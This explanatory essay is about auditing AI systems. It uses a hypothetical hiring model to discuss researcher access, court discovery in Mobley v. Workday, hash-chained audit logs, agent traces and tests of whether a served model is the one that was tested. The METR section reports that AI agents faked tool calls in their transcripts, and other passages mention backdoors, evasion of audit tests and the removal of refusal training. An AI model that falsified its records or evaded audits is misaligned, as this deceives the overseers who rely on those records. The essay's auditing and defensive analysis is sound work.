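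The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that almost seven months after the portal opened, no researcher had obtained internal data, though a Commission official said that regulators were getting closer. It is too early to call the scheme a failure, but the delay means that nobody should expect it to produce evidence during an election campaign.

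Enforcement has gone further on public data. The Commission accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The list of regulated services now includes ChatGPT, which is classified as a search engine because the law has no category for chatbots, according to notes on a September conference talk in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). A researcher who wants to examine the hiring vendor still has no claim under Article 40, because the vendor has far fewer than 45 million users.

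### Testing without permission

That researcher could open an account and start testing, but the vendor could close the account. Terms of service often forbid what testers need to do, such as provoking harmful output or sending thousands of similar inputs. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he tested whether its image generator would reproduce stills from films.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for the research. To support the technical promise, an independent body could review applications or hear appeals. The technical promise probably matters more from day to day, because a suspended account ends a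 study faster than a lawsuit does. Several developers already protected people who looked for security holes, but that protection did not clearly extend to tests for bias or other harmful behaviour.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report stating which version the tester used and how to reproduce the problem. They wanted developers to run programmes that accept such reports and give the sender legal protection. They also proposed a shared centre to pass reports on, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. If a tester found that the hiring model marked down people with career gaps, and the cause lay in the underlying language model, the centre could warn every vendor that had built on it.

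Companies object that people who want dangerous output will call themselves researchers. A rule based on conduct partly addresses this, because a tester who keeps to agreed limits, stays away from other users' data and reports before publishing behaves differently from someone who collects recipes for poison. But the company often can't tell them apart during a test. It seems reasonable to let the company block a dangerous test at once, provided that it has to give reasons and someone else can overrule it.

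Companies sometimes have sound privacy reasons for blocking outside audits, but they can also use privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy under its agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission's acting head of consumer protection wrote back that the agreement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

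### Affected people as auditors

Users sometimes find what a company's own testers have missed. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to favour white faces. They posted long images with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other to see which one the preview kept. Twitter had tested the cropping model for bias before launch and found none. It ran new tests and published the results, which showed a difference of 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. It then stopped automatically cropping most images.

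Shen, DeVos and colleagues studied cases like this in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). They argue that ordinary users notice harms that experts overlook, because users encounter the system in real situations and bring their own experience to it. The posts gave Twitter a specific problem to investigate, but they could not establish on their own how large the bias was, because people share the striking examples and leave thousands of uneventful crops unposted.

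Better tools can make these audits more systematic. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues had people without technical training examine a model that rates how toxic online comments are. Each participant rated a small set of comments, and the tool used those ratings to predict how they would judge many more. Participants could then look for comments where the model disagreed with them and write up what they found. This would be harder with the hiring model, because an applicant sees only one decision and usually not the score.

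Affected people can also use data protection law. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation lets them demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and some information about automated decisions, though courts are still working out the scope of this right to explanation. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, supported by a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to get their data. The companies argued that the drivers were abusing the right by seeking data for a labour dispute. In March 2021 the district court rejected that argument, but it also rejected many of the drivers' requests.

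The drivers did better on appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several of them for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The appeal court found that the human involvement shown to it was little more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. It ordered Uber to explain them and Ola to disclose more about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. The court did not accept that trade secrets justified refusing all disclosure. Six months later, the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with part of the ruling.

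A process audit that found a written policy of human review might well have recorded the requirement as met. The drivers knew that nobody had asked for their side before cutting them off. But each driver was entitled only to his or her own data, and one record can't show whether the system treats a group worse, so drivers have to pool what they receive. Anna Weber could likewise ask for her application, her score and the notes on it, but not for the scores of the men who applied in the same week.

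### What a lawsuit can force open

A plaintiff in an American lawsuit can in principle get those other scores. In discovery, before trial, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. *Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent test of this for hiring software, has so far shown how hard the evidence is to get.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Some applicants received rejections within hours. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the applicants argue disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms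 one group more than others. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control whom they reject.

The court has let the applicants treat Workday as an agent of the employers, but only for what Workday's own AI does. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that this does not cover screening by criteria the employer chose. So the applicants need to know which features each employer had switched on and what those features did to each application.

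In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to deny them notice of the case. In July she ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled tools from HiredScore, a company it had bought, HR Dive reported. Workday objected that wider disclosure of its customers would hurt its business. Lin accepted that it might, and had Workday send a list of employers to an administrator, according to HR Dive.

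The applicants also wanted Workday's own bias tests and its customers' data on applicants. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused both requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Beeler still thought the tests had some value as evidence, according to Favro, in *AI Governance*. She held that mentioning the bias testing in a public fact sheet did not oblige Workday to show the results.

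Beeler found that Workday's contracts gave it no right to obtain the applicant data from customers on demand. Some customers had already told the applicants' lawyers to ask Workday for it. But she ordered Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

The effects showed in Workday's latest filings, on 10 November 2026. In September, the applicants had asked to bring the case on behalf of much larger groups, defined by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that for most of them "there is no evidence" that its AI had scored them, and that the applicants' expert had not analysed age because the data did not include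 it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday also pointed out that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason not to blame the software for every rejection, but it doesn't rule the software out as a cause, because people who join a lawsuit have mostly been rejected. A real test would compare success rates for similar applicants at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on, and only the employers' records could support that comparison.

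The applicants' lawyers share the blame for the missing evidence. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin noted that they had received a customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of those customers by January. They also appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. A court can compel disclosure, but someone has to pay lawyers and experts to pursue it.

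The ruling on bias tests may matter beyond this case. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. One defense of this practice is that companies test more honestly when the results can't be used against them, but a rejected applicant would most like to see those same results. The practice also restricts how vendors can use the results. Favro notes that the privilege held because Workday limited the results to people who needed them for legal advice. If the hiring vendor wants customers to rely on its bias test, it has to show them the test, and may then have to show it to a court as well.

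### How much access outsiders should have

The case for giving these groups some standing is that they found things the people in charge had missed or not disclosed, including the gap in COMPAS's errors and the limited human review at Uber. That doesn't mean every group should see everything.

The most serious drawback of giving outsiders access is the risk to privacy. Rotterdam's file described the homes, health and finances of people on welfare. It held 315 details about each person, so removing the names gives limited protection. Outsiders often need less than they ask for. In *Mobley*, the applicants' lawyers requested names, then conceded that they didn't need them. When researchers need individual records, they can send their analysis to the organisation that holds the data and receive only totals, though they have to trust that organisation to run it properly.

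Security matters most while a system is in use. If Rotterdam had published its live model, people could have learned which answers lowered their scores. That risk mostly disappears once a model is retired. An auditor of a live model can usually delay publication until the owner has fixed the problem.

Trade secrets seem a weaker reason to withhold information than companies suggest. ProPublica measured COMPAS's errors without learning its formula, and a driver who asks why Uber deactivated his account isn't trying to compete with Uber. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason when someone asks for a private company's whole model.

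A sensible division would let anyone test a system from outside in good faith and obtain the records about themselves. Access to other people's data or to a company's internals would need approval from a judge or regulator. This arrangement would still leave out journalists. Article 40 reserves internal data for researchers attached to research organisations, and few newsrooms qualify. Lighthouse Reports got Rotterdam's model through freedom-of-information law, which applies to public bodies. A reporter investigating the private company that rejected Anna Weber could use neither route, and would have to find applicants willing to share their records or an employee willing to leak company records.

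## Keeping records that an auditor can test

A court order or audit clause can get an auditor a record only if the company saved it. If the hiring company never saved the cut-off in force on 4 March, the auditor can't get it in November. Somebody has to choose which records to keep while the system is still being built, before anyone knows which decisions will be disputed.

Many organisations don't keep records that an auditor can test. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation, particularly of their data, as slow and optional work. The records that do exist tend to be scattered. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out which version the customer used, how staff had configured it and who had approved it, investigators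 have to piece together evidence from configuration files, test software and old emails. The paper proposes keeping an audit trail, a time-ordered set of records from which someone can reconstruct a past decision and the system that made it.

### What to record before anyone asks

Ojewale and colleagues list what to record about a language model at each stage, from its training data to its daily use. Most of the list also applies to the hiring model.

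| Record | For the hiring model | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Where the vendor got its training applications and what it removed | Nobody can rule out that the vendor tested the model on applications it had trained on |
| Versions of model and settings | Identifiers for the model, its instructions and the cut-off, with dates | The claim that the model in use is the one the vendor tested |
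| Evaluation results | The test applications, their scores and the measure of fairness | Nobody can reproduce the vendor's result for men and women |
| Design decisions and sign-offs | Who chose 60 as the cut-off, why, and who approved the launch | Nobody can tell whether a change to 55 was authorised or a mistake |
| Each decision with its inputs | The application as the model received it, the score and the outcome | The claim that Anna Weber's rejection followed the rules |
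| Human overrides | Which rejections a recruiter reversed, and why | The claim that the model treats men and women alike, if the auditor has only final outcomes |
| Incidents | Complaints and faults, and what the company did about them | Any claim that the company fixed a known fault |

Overrides are easy to forget because they happen outside the model. In the earlier example, the model passed 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women. Suppose recruiters then passed 10 of the rejected men and 60 of the rejected women. The company would have passed 310 of each, and an auditor who saw only the final outcomes would conclude that the model passed both groups at the same rate.

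Engineers already use software that saves model versions and test scores, but it rarely records who agreed to a change. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging these decisions in the same place as the technical events, with separate entries for approvals, waivers of a normal requirement, and formal statements such as "the evaluation is complete". Each entry names the person responsible, the reason, and what the decision covers. If the company launched the model in one office before the bias test was finished, an auditor could look for a waiver to see whether someone had accepted that risk or overlooked it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly suggests that public agencies log who changed a system, on what authority and why.

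The entries also need shared identifiers for the model, the dataset and the place where the model runs, so that an auditor can retrieve everything about one system in order. This is harder when the vendor keeps some of the records and considers them confidential. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor give the company a signed reference to an entry in the vendor's log, with the model version but without the private details. The company can then link its records to the vendor's, but an auditor will still need the vendor to disclose the entry if its contents are disputed.

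Their evidence that this is practical is a small open-source program that adds logging to common training software with a few lines of code. This suggests that the technical part is easy, but it doesn't show that busy managers will write honest reasons in the approval entries. The example investigations are also imaginary.

It is better to identify the claims people are likely to dispute, and keep the records needed to check them, than to record everything. Cobbe and colleagues warned that recording everything would make the useful evidence hard to find, and Waltersdorfer and colleagues also object on privacy grounds.

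### Working back from claims in Moodle

Fernsel and colleagues did this for Moodle's dropout predictions, where they could effectively audit only three of seven claims. For each claim, they filled in a grid with rows for the subject of the evidence (the whole system, the model or the data) and columns for its form (documentation, logs, or sources such as code and raw data). They then compared the evidence an auditor would need with the evidence they could get.

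The best evidence that the predictions are good would be a repeat of the developer's own evaluation. The documentation names the training methods but leaves out settings such as the number of training rounds, which appear only in the source code. An earlier study of the code also found an undocumented 500-megabyte limit on training data. Someone who followed the documentation could therefore evaluate a different model. Invented student records would not have solved the shortage of test data, because Moodle has no way to import data for the model and the model needs records that are consistent across a whole course.

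Other gaps were in research and planning, which logs cannot fill. Moodle's documentation explains the educational theory behind its two main indicators, which measure how deeply students engage with the material and with other people, but cites no study showing that they predict dropout. The researchers also found no sign that the developers had considered the risk of bias.

To test the claim that the feature reduces dropout, the researchers suggest that an auditor with access to a live installation could look at teachers' feedback, since teachers can mark a student as incorrectly flagged. This seems too weak, because the feedback would only show whether the predictions were right. An auditor would need to compare similar courses with and without the feature to learn whether it kept anyone enrolled.

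The study covers one product, and the researchers assessed whether it could be audited but did not carry out a full audit. The study recommends giving auditors their own type of account, keeping the individual predictions from each evaluation, and letting auditors change the test settings. These recommendations are still easy to apply elsewhere. The hiring company could fill in the same grid before buying the model and ask the vendor about every empty cell.

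### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

Even a complete log is poor evidence if the company can quietly edit it after a complaint. A common protection uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes its hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which nobody can work by hand. A toy version is enough to show the idea. Start from 500. For each entry, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last three digits:

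hₙ = (7 × hₙ₋₁ + xₙ) mod 1000

Suppose Anna Weber's application scored 62, above the cut-off, and the company rejected her by mistake. After she complains, someone changes the score to 58 to make the rejection look correct.

| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut-off set to 60 | 560 | 560 |
| 2 | Anna Weber's application scores 62 (edited to 58) | 982 | 978 |
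| 3 | The next application scores 71 | 945 | 917 |
| 4 | Cut-off set to 55 | 670 | 474 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 978 for the second entry, but the log still has 982, so the edit is visible. If the person who made the edit also replaces 982 with 978, the mismatch moves to the third entry, whose stored hash was calculated from 982. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash. With the toy formula, they could instead change the next applicant's score from 71 to 99, which brings the third hash back to 945. SHA-256 is designed to prevent this, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry that produces the same hash.

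Anyone who controls the whole log can still recalculate everything. The chain would then run 560, 978, 917, 474 and pass every check. The original chain would also pass if someone deleted the fourth entry, because the first three form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes screening software for AI that designs genetic material, acknowledges both problems in its own log. Both changes can be detected if someone else holds the latest hash and the number of entries. If the company's outside auditor had received "670, four entries" on the evening of 4 March, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one would match.

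Replaying the chain can therefore confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log only if the result is checked against a hash held outside the company. Ojewale and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that replay can confirm this while treating the outside hash as optional. A copy of the hash on the same computer as the log helps less. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), about memory software for AI agents, describes a separate file that stores the chain's length and latest hash, but makes clear that this does not replace a remote copy. Even with a remote copy, a company that sends its hash once a night can still change that day's entries in the afternoon.

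An auditor can't use a hash chain to detect entries that were never written or were false from the start. The chain will still be valid if the software fails to log 60 rejections, or if a recruiter records "reviewed by a person" without opening the application. To find these problems, the auditor has to compare the log with records from another system. The careers website might show that 2,000 applications arrived when the log contains 1,940 scores, or the document system might show that nobody opened Anna Weber's file.

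### What a usable agent trace holds

An AI agent needs a longer record because it takes many actions on the way to a result. If the company replaced its scoring model with an agent that reads applications, contacts referees and emails candidates, a log of final decisions would leave out most of what could go wrong. A usable trace of one run would hold:

- the agent's instructions, the version of its model, and the tools and permissions it had;
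- every use of a tool, with the exact input and what came back;
- every permission check, with its result and the person or rule behind it;
- messages to and from other agents, with identifiers for both sides;
- a time and sequence number for each action;
- any restart or gap in the recording;
- any reasoning text the model wrote;
- the final result, and any human approval.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best public example of what outsiders can do with such traces. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI after a security incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The investigators used about 1,300 transcripts and a collection of messages between the agents to reconstruct which models took part, what instructions they had, the order of the main events,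 how the agents divided up work, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. They could also follow how one agent's action led to another's by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them.

Some of the difficulties came from missing fields. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate these times, and it tested its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

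How OpenAI selected the transcripts also mattered. It first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a set chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board in the period, and METR substantially revised its report. An auditor should prefer the second kind of selection, because a search for known misconduct tends to miss misconduct that nobody has recognised yet.

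METR also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out others that were harder to detect. This is a strong reason to keep the log where the agent can't alter it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a system in which a separate computer decides whether an agent may use a tool and writes each decision to a hash chain. The agent can't easily rewrite the record of its requests, though it can still misuse a permitted tool.

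Few companies will keep traces of this quality for every run unless they expect to need them. Shortly before its investigation at OpenAI, METR urged AI companies to systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

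An auditor inside the vendor can easily check that the model tested is the one customers use, by calculating a hash of the model file during the test, calculating it again on the computer that serves customers, and comparing the two. The settings, including the model's instructions and the cut-off, need to be checked the same way. The auditor has to calculate the hashes or watch someone do it, because a hash that the vendor types into a report is only the vendor's claim.

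A customer with only black-box access has to judge from the outputs. A single answer proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the customer has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to do this with a standard statistical test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, then estimates the distance between the two collections:

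D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, E means an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word or word fragment. Suppose answers from the trusted copy match one another in 20 positions on average, answers from the service match one another in 24, and answers from different sources match in 15. The distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 15 = 14. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero. To test whether a distance of 14 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and count how often the distance is at least 14.

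With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77% of changes such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. A provider might have compressed the model, added a hidden watermark or made a programming error, so a difference didn't prove dishonesty. But few providers had told their customers about any such change.

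Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later assumed, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that some providers would try to avoid detection. They found that programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from a compressed copy. Asking the model its name didn't help much either, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the advertised model. The researchers got stronger evidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, but many services don't reveal them.

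Two other 2025 proposals make fuller use of a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the service's answers against answers from the copy, and unevenly spread ranks suggest a different model. *DiFR* (2025) reruns the request on the copy with the same settings and starting point for the random choices, then scores each word the provider returned. Harmless rounding can cause small differences, which the method has to separate from a real change. The method also depends on the provider disclosing its settings.

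Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 models sold by three such services and found that 11 failed a test of their identity. When the team set up services whose true model it knew, this test wrongly flagged 3% of those without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with about 19% missed by the 2024 test. The results provide little evidence about official providers, but researchers had used services of this kind in 187 academic papers.

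A model that passes an identity test may still behave differently from the official service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were identified as the right model, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had limited how much the model could reason before answering. Customers therefore also need to test performance on their own tasks.

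Honest providers can trigger false alarms because they choose different settings and seldom document them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these differences from model substitution. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, relative to what is typical of that model's own output. Honest settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. With 200 requests, it kept false alarms below 7% for all 26 honest services, and in 13 of 16 tested settings it caught at least 69% of providers that swapped one answer in ten. Two older tests, including the one from 2024, caught none when they were adjusted to allow for the same range of honest settings.

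That is much worse than the older test did for Zhang and colleagues, but the dishonest services they tested replaced every answer. *API-TAIL* also has a serious gap. With ordinary user settings, it caught none of the one-in-ten swaps when the substitute was the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform. This may be the most likely change for the hiring company, since the developer behind the vendor's tool could move the tool between releases without anyone meaning to cheat.

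The hiring company has no trusted copy of the vendor's model, so it has to rely on repeated tests like the weekly one suggested earlier. It can save a large sample of outputs during the audit to use as the reference, as Gao and colleagues also describe. It should mix new applications with the old ones so that the vendor can't recognise the test.

Providers could remove much of this guesswork by cooperating. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can certify which model it is running, though using it is somewhat slower and less convenient. Another option is to attach a mathematical proof to each answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to make such proofs work for commercial language models. Anyone with an ordinary computer could then check that an answer came from the model and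 settings the provider had committed to, including hidden instructions, while the model stayed secret. Auditors could record the commitment in their reports, and customers could check later answers against it, within the method's small error allowance.

### Documentation and logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which here is the vendor. As Verma and colleagues, Fernsel and colleagues and Ojewale and colleagues describe them, the main ones are:

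- a system for managing risks (Article 9) and rules for handling data (Article 10);
- technical documentation of the system, its models and its data (Article 11), which the provider must keep (Article 18);
- automatic logs that let regulators check whether the system worked as intended (Article 12);
- information for the organisations that use the system, including how well it performs (Article 13);
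- monitoring after the system goes on sale (Article 72).

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them. They now apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the hiring company has to get these records through its contract.

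The Act should help most with the claim about versions, because a vendor that documents its models and logs their use will probably have to identify them. It is less certain to help Anna Weber, because a log can show that the system ran as intended but omit a recruiter's override, which may happen in the company's own software. Software also can't determine compliance by itself. The compliance checker in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* rightly leaves the risk category "undetermined" until someone supplies the system's intended use and each organisation's role.

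### Keeping evidence while erasing personal data

Good audit records contain personal data, which organisations must handle carefully under privacy law. An auditor needs Anna Weber's application to check her rejection, and applicants' sex to test whether the model treats men and women alike. Under Europe's data protection law, organisations should delete personal data when they no longer need it, and people can sometimes demand deletion earlier. But deleting an entry from a hash chain would break the chain.

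*aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the personal content in the log in encrypted form, while the chain covers only the decision and a hash of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the decision was.

The hash of a short, predictable item can reveal the item. If a hash covers only a score from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to each item before hashing it, and erasing that value along with the content, prevents this.

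Staff have privacy interests too. Signed entries make it harder for a manager to deny approving something, but they also expose a recruiter who records that her manager told her to ignore a warning about bias. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a log of how the public influences AI projects, warns that signatures can open people to pressure. The log allows people to sign under a pseudonym or have a trusted steward sign for them.

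No technique lets an auditor examine an application that the company has erased. The chain might prove that the company rejected application 1187 with a score of 58, but nobody could run the application through the model again or check whether a long illness had lowered the score. Totals for men and women would survive, but an auditor couldn't use them to investigate a new question about older applicants. A reasonable compromise is to keep full applications until the deadline for legal complaints has passed, and to keep versions, cut-offs, scores and overrides, with names removed, for longer. The company can let far fewer people see the full applications than the rest of the log.

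The company also has a selfish reason to delete records early, since deleted records can't be used against it. So it should set the retention period before the system goes live, record that period in the audit trail, and stop deleting relevant records as soon as someone complains. If the company deletes Anna Weber's application a week after her letter arrives, the entry recording the deletion will at least show when it happened.

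## Choosing how much access the auditor gets

Good records are no use to an auditor who can't see them, so the hiring company and its vendor also have to decide how much access to give. More access lets an auditor answer more questions, but it exposes trade secrets and personal data, and the extra work costs money. How much access the auditor needs depends mainly on the claim being checked. Checking whether the model passes men and women at similar rates takes far less access than ruling out a rare failure.

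### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the system's internals, such as the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and run the full model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and can retrain a copy. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documents and staff.

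| Access | A question it can settle about the hiring model | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Do two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get the same score? | Which part of the system causes any difference? |
| Grey-box | How close did Anna Weber's application come to passing? | Could some unusual application trigger an absurd score? |
| White-box | Can meaningless text added to an application raise its score? | Why did the vendor choose those applications for training? |
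| Outside-the-box | Did the vendor test for bias before launch, and how did it respond? | How does the current model score people? |

Grey-box access is useful if the model writes its scores as text and chooses its words partly at random. The model might have given Anna Weber 58 when it had a 45% chance of giving her 60 or more, in which case her rejection was close to a coin toss. An auditor with grey-box access could see this immediately from the probabilities, while one with black-box access would have to submit her application many times to find out.

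Black-, grey- and white-box access are successive levels, each including everything in the one before. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels, so an auditor could read every document the vendor has and still be unable to run one application through the model.

### Whether queries are enough

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least black-box access. They compare kinds of access by what each would reveal about the system people face. Training data doesn't show how that system behaves, because developers can train many different models on the same data, and those models can differ in accuracy and fairness. Knowing the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights, has the same limitation. Only the trained model shows how the system behaves, and black-box access, which lets auditors query the model,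 is the least intrusive way to examine it.

Queries also have practical advantages. The vendor doesn't have to reveal its design, and the auditor can try situations that haven't come up yet. The auditor can also reuse the same test after the vendor rebuilds the model, or run it on a competitor's product. Testing human recruiters this way would be slow, and they could behave better while someone was watching. An AI vendor could also recognise the test applications and treat them differently, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say that a black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. They list this kind of manipulation among the problems left for later work.

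Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor with only queries has to guess which ones matter. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, because nobody thinks to include the trigger. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Even when queries reveal a fault, they do little to help fix it. If the hiring system is a filter followed by a language model, an auditor who sees only final scores can't tell which of the two is lowering people's scores.

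An auditor with the weights can search for failures much more efficiently. For example, the auditor can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would change the output, and follow them towards a failure instead of trying inputs at random. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on models with public weights, then tried them on the closed models.

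White-box access also lets an auditor retrain a copy of the model to see what it could still do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but several research teams have removed almost all of this protection by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who only queried the finished model might conclude from its refusals that it could no longer help with such requests. This mistake matters if the weights could leak or if customers can retrain the model. Auditors with the weights can also study what a model represents internally, as researchers have done with a model trained to have a hidden objective.

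The two papers disagree less than Casper and colleagues' title suggests. Cen and Alur say that queries aren't always sufficient. They argue that a black-box audit can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not show whether the model made a mistake in a particular case. They recommend adding grey-box access and other information when the audit question requires it. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful, and every auditor with white-box access can make them.

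They differ on how much access an auditor should get by default. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that works for thousands of systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for closer scrutiny, with safeguards against leaks. Much of this disagreement comes from their choice of examples, and each view seems right for its own case. Cen and Alur's main case is a law about hiring tools, under which the auditor has to measure average pass rates. Casper and colleagues are mostly thinking of the most capable models, where one rare failure could do great harm.

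Companies have an interest in how much access auditors get. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur's argument gives it some support, since code alone doesn't determine how a trained model behaves. But that is only a reason to let auditors query the model as well as read its code.

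### How many applicants an auditor needs

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's rules require impact ratios, which compare the pass rates of different groups, and enough data to make the audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the rules include no method for judging statistical significance.

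Suppose an auditor has the hiring model's results for 200 men and 200 women, and that 80 of the men (40%) and 56 of the women (28%) passed. The ratio is 28/40, or 0.70. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the auditor divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap to expect from chance alone:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

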